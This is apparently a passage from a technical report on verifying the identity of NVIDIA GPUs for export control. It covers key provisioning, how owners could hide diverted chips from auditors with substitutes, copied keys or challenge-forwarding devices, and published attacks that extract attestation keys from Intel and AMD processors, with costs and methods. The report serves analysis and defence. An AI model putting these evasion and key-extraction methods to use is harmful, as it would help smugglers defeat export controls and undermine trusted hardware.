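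*p* = *kM* + (65537^*a* mod *M*)

Here *M* is the product of the first few dozen primes, and *k* and *a* are random. Because *M* is so large, there are far fewer candidate primes than there should be. A vulnerable key is also easy to recognise, because the product of two such primes is also a power of 65537 modulo *M*.

Nemec and colleagues found the flaw and described in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017) how to recover the primes from the public key alone. They estimated that a 1,024-bit key would take at most 97 days on one processor core and cost $40 to $80 in rented computing time. A 2,048-bit key would take about 141 years on one core and cost $20,000 to $40,000. Chips with the flaw had been on the market since at least 2012. Estonia suspended the certificates of about 760,000 identity cards. Infineon supplied corrected software and noted that Germany's federal security office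 had certified the software function without finding a weakness.

An elliptic-curve private key can be almost any random number in a large range, so a GPU has no need for this shortcut. But the case shows that certification can miss a structural fault for years, and that such a fault can expose every affected device at once, even if the private keys have never left their chips.

### The root key

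An attacker with the root key can create new intermediate and issuing authorities and use them to certify any number of false chips. NVIDIA could revoke each false authority it discovered, but the attacker could create another in a fraction of a second. The root key doesn't reveal existing chips' private keys, so a register of public keys would still protect chips recorded before the theft.

An attacker who controls the root for device identities does not necessarily control which firmware counts as approved. Gu and colleagues show that the verifier uses a separate root certificate for NVIDIA's reference measurements. This separation offers limited protection, because a fake chip can report measurements that NVIDIA has already approved.

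The only complete remedy is for every verifier to replace its copy of the root, which is slow even when no key has been stolen. Google planned for years to move Android attestation to a new root. Bayton's *key attestation root certificate change* warned operators to add the new root before 10 April 2026, or their systems would start rejecting most modern Android devices.

### Keeping signing keys under control

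A facility's key is usually protected by a hardware security module (HSM). An attacker who takes over the computer connected to an HSM can't simply copy the key, but can send the HSM signing requests, as happened at DigiNotar. The maker can limit the damage by setting a quota, such as 1,200 signatures for a batch of 1,200 chips. Caliptra's reference fuse layout also reserves 16 bytes to identify the HSM used in manufacturing. If someone later broke into that HSM, the identifier could help the maker trace the chips it had certified.

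Split control requires several people to cooperate before anyone can use a key. One method divides the key into shares. For example, if the secret is 7, it can be encoded in the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. Three officers each receive one point on the line: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can combine their points to draw the line and read the secret where it crosses the vertical axis. One officer alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real schemes use very large numbers and calculate with remainders.

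Split control works well for a root key, which a company might use a few times a year. A facility that certified two million GPUs a year would need a signature about every 16 seconds, so people could approve only whole batches. They would have to trust the equipment to fill each batch with keys from real chips. Split control also fails if the officers who share it collude, or if a government can compel them all. It offers little assurance to a state that distrusts NVIDIA if only NVIDIA's employees enforce it.

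Manufacturers can also keep the signing key out of the factory. The Android Open Source Project prefers that they extract each device's public key and upload it to a server. They can instead sign the keys themselves, but the project's *Remote Provisioning HAL* warns that they then need well-secured HSMs and possibly a factory audit. Uploading leaves no signing key at the factory to steal. However, anyone who can add entries to the server's list can still add a key from a laptop instead of a genuine device, so the upload needs as much protection as the HSM did.

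The same document plans for the chip's supplier, as well as the phone manufacturer, to record or certify the keys at its own site. If the server accepted only keys that both companies had reported, an intruder at only one site could no longer add a false device. For a GPU, the company that packages the chip and the one that builds it into a server could play these roles.

### Logs and counts

If every signature leaves an entry in a log, the maker can later look for certificates that should not exist. The log must be on a separate system and should be hard to alter. One way to make it so is to have each entry include a hash of the previous one, so that changing an old entry changes every later hash. Website certificates already have public logs of this general kind, and major browsers reject certificates without proof of logging.

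Requiring verifiers to check for a log entry is essential against a stolen key. The thief signs forged certificates on their own computer, so the certificates don't appear in the factory's log, and a verifier that doesn't consult the log will accept them. If the verifier requires an entry, the thief has to get each forgery into the log, where someone can find it. NVIDIA doesn't appear to offer a public log of GPU certificates, but according to Nertney, a verifier can fetch a GPU's certificate from an NVIDIA service using an identifier embedded in the chip. The company therefore seems to keep copies, which could be used to build a public log.

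A log entry for a fraudulently requested certificate looks like any other, so someone must also compare the log with production records. Suppose a facility tests 1,200 GPUs, rejects 90 and logs 1,113 certificates. The 1,110 GPUs that passed account for all but three of the certificates. Some of those three may be innocent, for example if a machine crashed and requested a second certificate for the same chip.

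An insider could avoid the discrepancy by recording three rejected chips as good, or by using the certificates of chips that broke later. If a facility scrapped 100,000 chips in a year, a 1% error in that count could hide 1,000 false identities. Comparing individual dies is stricter than comparing totals, because each certificate would have to match a die at a known position on a known wafer, and an independent party would have to confirm that the die reached a customer or that the facility destroyed it.

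Even a perfect count of certificates wouldn't reveal a copied database of secrets or a weak random number generator, because neither produces an extra certificate. To guard against a weak generator, the maker can hash randomness from the die together with randomness from the factory, so that an attacker would have to know both. The factory then contributes to the secret but can't determine it, provided the die's contribution is unpredictable and stays on the die.

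### Certificates from the owner

A data-centre operator can also issue its own certificates when devices arrive. The Open Compute Project explains that the operator needs to trust the maker's certificate authority only at that moment. If someone later steals the maker's keys, they can create counterfeit chips with valid maker certificates, but verifiers that accept only the operator's certificates will reject those chips. The operator can also use other evidence, such as delivery records, when it issues the certificates.

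The protection begins only when the operator issues its certificate. If the maker's authority was already compromised, the operator may certify a false device. If someone had already copied the chip's secret, they could use the operator's certificate for the same key just as they could use the maker's. Caliptra's local identity key, which includes random bits added after delivery, was designed to protect against a copied secret.

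Only some NVIDIA hardware supports this approach. The BlueField-3 network processor, described in NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates*, has slots for customers' certificate chains, as does the ConnectX-8, but the external roots of trust in switch trays have none. Gu and colleagues describe only NVIDIA's own chain for the H100, but a regulator could still get much of the same benefit by recording each GPU's public key on delivery and rejecting any other key.

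## Swapping one chip for another: what the signature check catches

Suppose a regulator records the public keys of 1,000 H100s when they arrive at a data centre. Before an auditor returns with the list of keys, the owner secretly ships 50 of the GPUs abroad and puts other devices in their slots. This is whole-chip substitution, in which an owner presents another device as the registered chip.

The auditor sends a new nonce to each slot and can check the answers in one of two ways. A product check tests whether any genuine NVIDIA GPU signed the answer. It covers the nonce, the signature, the certificate chain, revocation and the firmware measurements. A register check covers the same items and also compares the GPU's public key with the list.

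The list has to contain the public halves of the device identity keys, because the attestation keys change with each firmware update.

### Five ways to fill an empty slot

The cheapest replacement is a dummy with no key. It can't sign, so the auditor gets 950 valid answers and 50 failures. A small computer that imitates a GPU also fails, because it can't sign the new nonce. An NVIDIA GPU older than the Hopper generation should fail too, since it lacks the on-chip root of trust that Hopper introduced.

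A newer GPU of a cheaper model has its own key and NVIDIA certificate, so it passes the signature check if the auditor's software accepts every certificate chain that leads to NVIDIA's root. To exclude it, the auditor must also check the model, and the certificate is the best place to look. The reference files for the driver list only the die, such as GH100, which several models share. The configuration fuses are doubtful evidence because a developer has already altered them on older cards.

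A substitute H100 passes the product check because its model, firmware and certificates are all in order. The register check catches the swap because 50 responses come with public keys that aren't on the register, and 50 registered keys are missing from the responses. The auditor then knows which GPUs are missing, but not where they went.

A device with a copied key passes both checks. If someone has extracted the private keys of the 50 diverted GPUs, or copied them at the factory, a single ordinary computer could answer for all 50 slots. An owner who extracts the keys would need a method that leaves the GPUs working, since there is little point in destroying 50 GPUs to hide their export.

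The owner can also fill the slot with a device that forwards each challenge to the diverted GPU and returns its answer. The signature is genuine and the key is on the list, so both checks succeed. Only other evidence, such as a suspicious delay, could reveal the swap.

| What is in the slot | Passes the product check? | Passes the register check? |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy with no key | No | No |
| Genuine GPU of a cheaper model | Yes, unless the auditor also checks the model | No |
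| Another genuine H100 | Yes | No |
| Device with the registered chip's copied key | Yes | Yes |
| Device that forwards challenges to the diverted chip | Yes | Yes |

### Why an owner would swap one H100 for another

An owner could export 50 working H100s and put 50 defective ones in their place. An H100 with faulty memory might cost little, and it could still pass the signature check if its security processors start and sign. Using working H100s as the replacements may be pointless, because the owner could have exported those instead.

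The owner can also move the replacements between sites. Suppose the owner has diverted 50 GPUs from each of four data centres. If an auditor visits the sites on different days and uses only a product check, the owner could hide all 200 gaps by driving one set of 50 spares from site to site.

The owner may not even need spares. If the auditor doesn't compare the public keys in the answers, the owner's software can send the challenges for all 50 empty slots to a single H100, which also answers for its own slot. The auditor would then count 1,000 valid signatures from 950 GPUs.

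An auditor can easily catch some swaps without a register by saving the public keys from each audit. The auditor can check these keys for duplicates within and between sites, and compare them with the keys found on the next visit to detect any swap made since the last audit. A swap made before the first audit remains hidden because the auditor has no earlier keys to compare.

### Keeping the list right

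A register check depends on the register being accurate. If the 50 GPUs were never on the list, the auditor would expect 950 answers, get 950, and find nothing wrong. This could happen if the regulator compiled the list from shipping documents, which can be forged. Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, reports that Taiwan has indicted nine people for allegedly helping to forge documents to cover up illegal exports of AI servers. They reportedly include a senior manager at NVIDIA and two employees of the American server maker Supermicro. Insiders like these could also help to tamper with a list of keys, so the regulator would want to compare the maker's records with keys it has itself collected from the chips.

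The list also has to be updated when GPUs are replaced. If 3% of the GPUs fail each year, an honest owner will have replaced 30 of the 1,000 by the next annual audit, and all 30 replacements will fail the register check. If the auditor routinely accepts "it broke" as an explanation, a dishonest owner could export 30 working GPUs, buy 30 others and report the originals as broken.

The auditor could ask to see the broken GPUs, but a GPU that no longer starts can't sign a challenge, so the auditor would have to rely on its printed serial number, which the owner may have copied onto a piece of scrap. A stricter rule would require the owner to send broken GPUs back to NVIDIA, which may be able to identify a dead chip with its factory test equipment. The regulator would replace the old key on the list with the new one only after NVIDIA confirmed the return.

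Even with a perfect list, the register check catches a swap only if the registered key has stayed in its chip and the chip isn't responding from somewhere else.

### Moving the key without the GPU

The H100's device identity key is on the same die as the circuits that do the arithmetic. If an owner peels off the labels and mounts the GPU on another board, it will still sign with its registered key. The owner also can't leave the key in the data centre and send only the arithmetic circuits abroad.

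Other components, such as the NVSwitch chips in a GB200 rack, attest through what NVIDIA calls an external root of trust, a separate security chip that holds the key. Repair shops routinely remove soldered chips with hot air and attach them elsewhere, so an owner could in principle move the security chip without moving the switch chip.

A security chip removed from its switch might well still pass the auditor's checks. Suppose an owner takes the chip off a switch tray, along with the two flash memories it measures, and mounts all three on a small circuit board with a power supply and a connection to the management controller. The measurements should still match because the contents of the flash memories haven't changed, and the chip still signs with the registered key. Unless the chip checks for the switch in some other way, the auditor will receive a valid report about a switch that is no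 longer connected to the chip. Nobody appears to have demonstrated this publicly on NVIDIA's hardware.

The simplest way for a maker to make such transplants harder is to let the security chip control whether the main component starts, so that a diverted switch won't work without its security chip. But the owner might replace that chip with one from a broken tray, or with a circuit that sends the same start signal. This protection would also be weak for GPUs, which can evidently run without an external root of trust, since only some boards carry one.

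A stronger method is to pair the two chips cryptographically. At the factory, the maker would write each chip's public key into the other's fuses. At every start, each chip would send the other a nonce and check the answer, and the security chip would include the result in its signed report. A security chip on its own would then have to report that its partner was missing. The main component would need its own key, and an owner could still try to connect the two chips over a long distance.

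If both chips have certified keys, the auditor can also demand a signature from each. NVIDIA's BlueField-3 network card has both an internal and an external root of trust, so an owner who left only the external chip could produce only one of the two signatures. Two valid signatures still wouldn't prove that the chips were on the same card.

Physical measures, such as glue that destroys the chip on removal or a seal over the pair, can also help, but someone has to inspect them in person.

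NVIDIA doesn't appear to have said publicly whether or how it pairs its external roots of trust with the components they measure. A register of GPUs should therefore use the key inside each GPU rather than the trusted platform module on the motherboard, because an owner could remove all the GPUs from a server and the module would still identify the server correctly.

### Replica servers in a warehouse

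US prosecutors have described a large substitution that used the crudest of the five methods. They allege that people connected with Supermicro diverted servers with NVIDIA GPUs to China through a company in Southeast Asia. The group allegedly filled the warehouse where the servers should have been with thousands of replicas (Fortune, 2026).

*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) summarises an indictment alleging that non-working replica servers were meant to convince the manufacturer's compliance staff that the real ones were still in Southeast Asia. Before a US Commerce Department check in December 2025, one of the defendants and a broker allegedly unpacked replicas, used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers, and repacked the replicas in the manufacturer's boxes. Surveillance cameras filmed this, according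 to the prosecutors. MLex's *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US to role in AI server diversion* reports that a consultant to Supermicro has since pleaded guilty to a role in the scheme.

Even a product check would have exposed the replicas, since a server that doesn't work can't sign anything. But a genuine server can't sign while it's in a box, so an auditor who accepts "in storage" as a reason for no response again has only the stickers as evidence. To use the keys, the auditor has to unpack the servers, connect them to power and send each GPU a challenge.

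EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) mentions an inspection involving 2,107 servers. Unpacking and starting that many would take about 700 hours at 20 minutes each.

Checking a random sample is much faster. If 50 of 1,000 GPUs are replacements, checking 10 at random finds at least one of them about 40% of the time, and checking 60 finds one about 96% of the time. These figures apply only if the auditor chooses the sample and the check can detect the kind of replacement used. Detecting a replacement that is another H100 requires a register check.

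### Fleet Intelligence

An auditor could remotely check every GPU that is switched on and connected to the internet. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service already does something similar. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require the service for "neocloud" providers (companies that mostly rent out GPUs to AI developers) outside the United States. According to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*, the service had been largely voluntary until then.

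NVIDIA says customers can use the tool to verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, a small fraction of those NVIDIA has sold.

Fleet Intelligence does use hardware attestation, but not on every GPU. In its introduction to the tool, NVIDIA describes the following steps:

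1. The customer installs an agent, a small program that runs on each server.
2. The agent requests measurements from the GPU, which come back with a signature based on the certificates in the GPU.
3. The agent sends this evidence to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, which returns a pass or a fail.

The check runs once a day or on demand, and the customer sees the result in an online inventory. Fleet Intelligence also monitors Hopper GPUs, but it supports attestation only on Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin. The owner in the example therefore couldn't use it to get signed attestations from the 1,000 H100s, which are Hopper GPUs.

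The H100 has the necessary key, and the Remote Attestation Service can already verify H100s, so the hardware doesn't explain this limit. For now, an H100 appears in the inventory because the agent reports it. NVIDIA publishes the agent's source code so customers can see which data it collects. But the agent runs on the owner's server, and a dishonest owner could run an altered version that reports 50 nonexistent GPUs. On a Blackwell GPU, an altered agent couldn't forge the signed measurements, although it could still falsify unsigned data such as temperatures.

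The attestation NVIDIA describes is mainly a product check, showing that a GPU is authentic and in a known-good configuration. NVIDIA likewise says in its documentation that the NVIDIA Attestation Suite, which includes the Remote Attestation Service, confirms that systems are "authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended". A different genuine GPU of the same model would meet that standard.

NVIDIA could turn this into a check against a register of the GPUs it has sold. The evidence includes the GPU's certificate, and NVIDIA seems to keep copies of the certificates it has issued. If it also recorded which customer bought each GPU, it could compare those records with the evidence and report any differences to the Commerce Department. The November announcement refers to "identity", so NVIDIA may already do this or plan to, but it hasn't published the procedure. An auditor would also want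 the results directly from NVIDIA, because the tool lets customers download reports on their own GPUs and a dishonest customer could edit a report before handing it over.

NVIDIA's introduction doesn't explain how the tool determines location. Customers can group their servers by site, but the grouping only records where they say the servers are. Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location*, a second-hand summary from before the launch, describes an optional check that sends a short message to the GPU and compares the response time with a table of expected values. The summary also says the service relies on security functions present since Hopper, which is hard to reconcile with the lack of attestation on Hopper GPUs.

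NVIDIA has been reluctant to present the tool as a defence against smuggling. When it announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, it confirmed that the tool could show which country a GPU was in but wouldn't discuss its use against smugglers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). In October 2026, it still avoided the question and called the known diversion of controlled products "insignificant". The November announcement, however, presents the tool as a way to combat smuggling. On 3 December, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed computers with NVIDIA chips were being smuggled (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

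The requirement applies to one group of customers, and smugglers can buy through others. Unenrolled GPUs never appear in the service. An enrolled GPU that is later diverted may stop responding, and someone then has to notice and investigate. NVIDIA says it will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery. These visits could complement the remote check, particularly if inspectors select GPUs at random and challenge them on the spot.

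### The Chip Security Act

Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026, and by July supporters were trying to include it and two other export-control measures in the annual defence bill. The Chinese government denounced the US curbs as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

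On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add the three bills to the defence package. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's report that Scott had not previously signalled support for them. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the text of the package, and the Act was not law. But Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act's chances are good if it stays in the package.

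The March text, which Rehman quotes, gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips. Commerce chooses the mechanism, which can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and the options include "periodic on-site audits or inventories". It could therefore comply by sending inspectors to count servers, without checking any keys. Inspectors who only counted servers and read serial numbers could accept replicas, as the inspectors in the warehouse allegedly did.

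Rehman also objects to the word "periodic", because an owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can prepare for them. In the 1,000-GPU example, the owner could bring back the missing 50 for a day and pass even a register check. Short notice makes this difficult, especially if the GPUs are in another country. Daily remote checks would make it harder still.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in a November interview that NVIDIA representatives had reacted to its technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this".

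Foster's account is second-hand evidence about NVIDIA's views. He says the company put nothing in writing, and it didn't respond when MIT Technology Review asked for confirmation. But Foster is better placed than most legislators to judge the engineering, since he designed several computer chips when he worked as a physicist. He had already said in a May 2025 Reuters article that much of the necessary technology was built into NVIDIA's chips, and independent experts agreed.

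The industry's objection is weak when applied to identity, because customers can already verify signed reports from H100s, and NVIDIA's own tool checks newer GPUs every day. Location is harder to verify. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method that times a GPU's signed answer to a server at a known place. According to Transformer, the technology already has commercial uses, and a demonstration with H100s has succeeded. But a demonstration with a cooperative owner doesn't show how well the method works against an owner who is trying to defeat it, or what to do about GPUs that are offline, so "untested" is a fairer criticism than "infeasible". The bill's supporters concede in a March 2026 letter, published by Senator Cotton's office, that "no tool is foolproof".

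Foster intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. According to Bot Mutiny, it would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and someone would have to verify the licence before the GPU could connect. In the 1,000-GPU example, this rule would target the 50 diverted GPUs directly, so it wouldn't depend on an auditor noticing their replacements. The licensing authority would still need a reliable record of which key belongs to which GPU.

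## Extracting keys from working hardware, and what a stolen key allows

To pass a register check with a copied key, an owner has to extract the key without destroying the GPU, which rules out reading the fuses with an ion beam. Attacks on a running chip can leave it working. They are possible because the chip has to calculate with its key to sign anything, and the time those calculations take, the power they draw and the data they move can reveal the key.

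### How a calculation gives away a key

The simplest way to multiply a point *G* by a secret number is to go through the number's binary digits. For each digit after the first, the chip doubles its running result, and if the digit is 1 it also adds *G*. For example, 11 is 1011 in binary, so the chip starts with *G*, doubles it to get 2*G*, doubles and adds to get 5*G*, and doubles and adds again to get 11*G*. Someone who records the chip's power consumption may be able to tell the two kinds of step apart and read off the digits. The total time reveals less, but it still suggests how many digits are 1.

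When a chip signs a message, it multiplies *G* by a new secret number *k*, which it chooses for that signature alone. It derives a number *r* from the point *kG* and computes

*s* = (*h* + *rd*) / *k*

Here *d* is the private key, *h* is the message's hash, and the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime *n*. The signature consists of *r* and *s*. An observer who knows *h*, *r* and *s* for a single signature and learns its *k* can rearrange the formula to get *d* = (*sk* − *h*) / *r*. With toy values of *n* = 101, *h* = 15, *r* = 7 and *s* = 6, a leaked *k* of 9 gives *d* = 39/7, which equals 20 because 7 × 20 = 140 leaves a remainder of 39 when divided by 101.

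Constant-time code, which takes equally long whatever the secret digits are, can prevent the timing leak, but it doesn't stop an attacker from making the chip miscalculate. A very short drop in supply voltage can corrupt a value or make a processor skip an instruction. If the skipped instruction belongs to a security check, the attacker's program may run and read the key.

The remaining leak is the traffic between a processor and its memory. Most of a server's memory is in plug-in modules outside the processor, and anyone with access to the machine can record the data passing between the two.

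### TEE.fail

Intel's server processors can protect a single program with a feature called SGX, or a whole virtual machine with one called TDX. Attestation for both depends on a small Intel-signed program that holds the Provisioning Certification Key, Intel's counterpart to a device identity key. The key belongs to one processor, Intel certifies it, and it certifies the attestation keys that sign reports. But the program that uses it runs on the processor's ordinary cores and keeps its working data in the memory modules.

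The processor encrypts this data deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer can't decrypt the ciphertext but can see when it recurs. Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail*, published in October 2025, that this is enough to steal the key.

To save time, Intel's signing program prepares a table of multiples of a point, then looks up one entry for each group of bits in *k*. If each group has four bits, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit *k* takes 64 lookups. The researchers placed an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its slot and recorded the encrypted traffic. They matched each ciphertext to a table entry, which revealed one group of bits per lookup, and recovered the private key from a single signing operation.

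The attack also required full control of the operating system, to steer the program's data onto the module the attackers were watching. A server's owner already has that control, but an outside thief would find it difficult to get.

The researchers bought the equipment second-hand for less than $1,000 and assembled the interposer with tweezers and simple soldering irons. They contrast this with an earlier figure of around $170,000 from a 2020 paper by Lee, Jung and colleagues, *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*. The two set-ups are not identical, because the earlier attack recorded which memory addresses a protected program used rather than matching ciphertexts. Even so, the new price makes such attacks affordable for hobbyists.

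The Intel server had all its security updates, and Intel's attestation system rated it "UpToDate", the best status. With the server's key, Chuang and colleagues certified attestation keys of their own and signed false reports on machines with no protection at all. BuilderNet, a system that assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions and handles millions of dollars a month, accepted these reports as genuine. Applications built with a tool called dstack accepted them too. For those applications, the researchers also presented a GPU report from a different computer, without extracting that GPU's key.

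The result on AMD's Zen 5 server processors was narrower. Chuang and colleagues recovered a signing key that OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, was using inside a confidential virtual machine. OpenSSL's code was constant-time, and the processor was hiding its ciphertexts from the host's software, but neither measure stops someone from reading the memory bus. They do not report extracting AMD's own key for signing attestation reports, which is in a separate security processor with its own on-chip memory.

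SGX on personal computers once used stronger memory encryption, but it could protect only 512 MB. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel switched to weaker encryption to raise the limit to a terabyte. They add that Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change the encryption in current chips, so an update can't fix the problem in existing processors.

### WireTap and Battering RAM

Two attacks published a few weeks earlier worked on servers with DDR4 memory, the generation before the DDR5 modules in TEE.fail. One of them, WireTap, came from researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, as TEE.fail did, and also used a passive interposer. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* gives the cost as less than $1,000. The team extracted an SGX attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

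Battering RAM is cheaper and more intrusive. Its interposer manipulates the signals between processor and memory, which gives the attacker access to memory that should be off limits. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed it with the University of Birmingham, says the device costs less than 50 euros and extracts sensitive information from Intel and AMD servers, though its announcement doesn't mention attestation keys. The university also warns that someone with brief access to a motherboard, such as a maintenance worker, could carry out the attack without leaving a trace.

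### Fault attacks on AMD's security processor

AMD's separate security processor protects its keys from someone watching the memory bus, but not from someone who disturbs its power supply. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren and Krachenfels, 2021) describes a fault attack on three generations of AMD's Epyc server processors, Zen 1 to Zen 3. The attack needed physical access and about $42 of equipment (a $30 microcontroller and a $12 device for rewriting flash memory).

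The fault hit the security processor while its read-only boot code was checking AMD's public key. When an attempt succeeded, the processor accepted the researchers' key instead of AMD's and ran their program. Only one or two attempts in a thousand succeeded, but the equipment could make 1,100 an hour without supervision. Preparing the Zen 3 system took less than four hours, and a successful attack then took about 47 minutes on average. That processor went through more than 480,000 attempts, so the method evidently doesn't ruin a chip quickly.

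The program read out the secrets used to derive the processor's endorsement keys. AMD certifies these keys, and the processor signs attestation reports with them. To prove the extraction worked, the researchers signed the title of their paper with the stolen keys. Anyone can check these signatures with public keys from AMD's servers.

AMD had designed the newest of these keys to limit the damage from a theft. The key depends on the firmware's version number, so a verifier that insists on new firmware will reject a key stolen from an old version. For a single piece of firmware, the method works like this. The chip starts with a secret for version 255, the highest possible, and hashes it once for each step down to the current version. Firmware at version 10 receives the result of 245 hashes. It can hash once more to get the secret for version 9, but it can't reverse the hash to get the one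 for version 11. (The real scheme repeats this for eight version numbers.)

This protects against a flaw in old firmware, but the fault attack took place before any firmware ran. The researchers labelled their program as version 255 and received the secret from the top of the chain. They could then compute valid keys for every version, including versions AMD had not yet released.

Jacob, Werling and colleagues (2023), in *faulTPM*, used the same weakness against AMD's firmware TPM, a trusted platform module that runs as software on the security processor. An attacker with two to three hours of physical access can extract a secret unique to the chip and decrypt everything the module stores. Many earlier TPMs were separate chips, and attackers could listen to their wires on the motherboard, which a TPM on the processor die doesn't have. Jacob and colleagues thought that listening to connections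 on the die would need expensive probing, which they had not seen anyone do to a firmware TPM. They avoided the need for probing by running their own code.

An attacker doesn't need to extract a chip's key if they can make the genuine chip attest to a machine whose protections are broken. *Fabricked* (2026) examines how misconfigured connections between parts of an AMD processor can undermine the security processor's protections.

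### What the makers promise

Intel and AMD responded to TEE.fail with security notices on 28 October 2025. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected, and repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for the same reason. AMD had privately acknowledged the 2021 fault attack but made no official statement about it.

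The Hacker News reported at the time that there was no evidence of anyone using TEE.fail outside the lab. That may reassure a cloud customer, but less so a regulator checking the hardware's owner, because the makers do not claim to protect against physical attacks, including those by the owner.

Customers can easily miss that chip makers exclude physical attacks from their guarantees. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) lists companies that advertise more protection than the chip makers promise. Cloudflare says it uses AMD's memory encryption to protect data if someone steals a server. Anthropic wrote that a protected environment "includes protections against physical attacks". Meta described protection even against people with physical access to the hardware.

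NVIDIA promises a little more than Intel and AMD do, since its GPUs are meant to withstand eavesdropping on a data bus. But a confidential GPU works with a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor, so a hospital that relies on both gets only the weaker promise for data that passes through the processor's memory.

### What changes when the key is in a GPU

The keys extracted in TEE.fail, WireTap and the AMD attacks all came from CPUs. Nobody appears to have published an extraction of a device identity key from an NVIDIA data-centre GPU.

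The TEE.fail method would not work on an H100 as it stands. The H100's identity key is in fuses on the die, and a dedicated security engine uses it, not a program on a general-purpose processor. The GPU's main memory is inside the same package as the die, so there is no slot for an interposer. The signing engines may use this memory. Gu and colleagues found that the GPU System Processor, which may be the part that signs attestation reports, loads its main firmware there. But an attacker could watch that traffic only by opening the package, which could easily destroy the GPU.

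Other accelerators may be easier targets. Wang and colleagues note that some, such as Arm's GPUs, share main memory with the processor, and that many of the accelerator designs they surveyed have no memory encryption and can't resist physical attacks. If an accelerator used its identity key for calculations in unencrypted shared memory, an attacker might not need to match ciphertexts.

Several kinds of attack on an H100 remain possible. The most obvious is a fault attack, because a GPU's security processors also start from read-only code and need a stable voltage. Fault attacks have broken other NVIDIA chips. In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) attacked the Tegra X2, a chip for cars and embedded devices that combines a processor with a small GPU. With cheap equipment, they ran their own code at the highest privilege level and extracted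 the boot code and the keys for decrypting later firmware. NVIDIA reproduced the attack and said that all newer Tegra chips had countermeasures.

The H100 is newer than the Tegra X2 and follows the GPU generations in which NVIDIA added protection against induced faults. An NVIDIA patent describes circuits in separately powered parts of a chip that monitor each other's voltage. Buhren and Krachenfels call the patent promising, but caution that a given detector may miss some disturbances and that electromagnetic pulses can cause faults without disturbing the power supply. Without a published test on an H100, outsiders can't tell how well NVIDIA's countermeasures work.

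An attacker may also find a bug in the read-only code and exploit it without a carefully timed fault. Temkin's *Vulnerability Disclosure* describes one in older Tegra chips that let an attacker run code before the chip locked away its secrets, including those in its fuses. According to Red Hot Cyber's *NVIDIA Tegra X2 Vulnerability* (2026), the researcher Amber Katze announced at a hacker congress in December 2025 that she had broken the Tegra X2's secure boot through its USB port.

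A third possible way to extract a key is to measure the chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions while it uses the key. The H100 uses its device identity key at each full reset, when it certifies the attestation key, so an owner who reset a GPU once a minute could record about 10,000 uses in a week. Gu and colleagues cite research on electromagnetic leaks from NVIDIA GPUs, but they don't mention anyone recovering an identity key this way, and NVIDIA hasn't published how well its signing circuits resist such attacks.

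### What a thief can do with each kind of key

The effect of a theft depends on the key's place in the certificate chain and on how many chips share it.

| Stolen secret | What the thief can imitate | Does a firmware update help? |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation key | One chip, with the firmware version named in the key's certificate | Yes, if verifiers then reject the old version |
| Device identity key | One chip, with any firmware | No |
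| Secret shared by many chips | Any chip that shares it | Not if it is in fuses or read-only memory |

An H100's attestation key depends on its firmware, so updating the firmware produces a new key. A thief can keep using the old key, whose certificate is still valid, until the verifier raises the minimum firmware version. After that, the thief must attack the updated GPU again. A regulator could take advantage of this by requiring a new version every few months. An owner who had diverted 50 GPUs would then have to repeat the attack on each one, which would be a nuisance unless the method was quick and reliable.

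A thief who has the device identity key can certify new attestation keys for whichever firmware the verifier will accept, as the TEE.fail team could for its Intel server. The thief still can't imitate another GPU, because each GPU has a different identity key.

A shared secret removes this limit. Chuang and colleagues showed this on Secret Network, a blockchain whose participants run private contracts inside SGX and whose currency was then worth $57 million. All the machines that validate its transactions share one master key. Without having to attack Intel's attestation, the researchers extracted a different key from a single machine and used it to obtain the master key, which gave them access to the whole network's confidential data.

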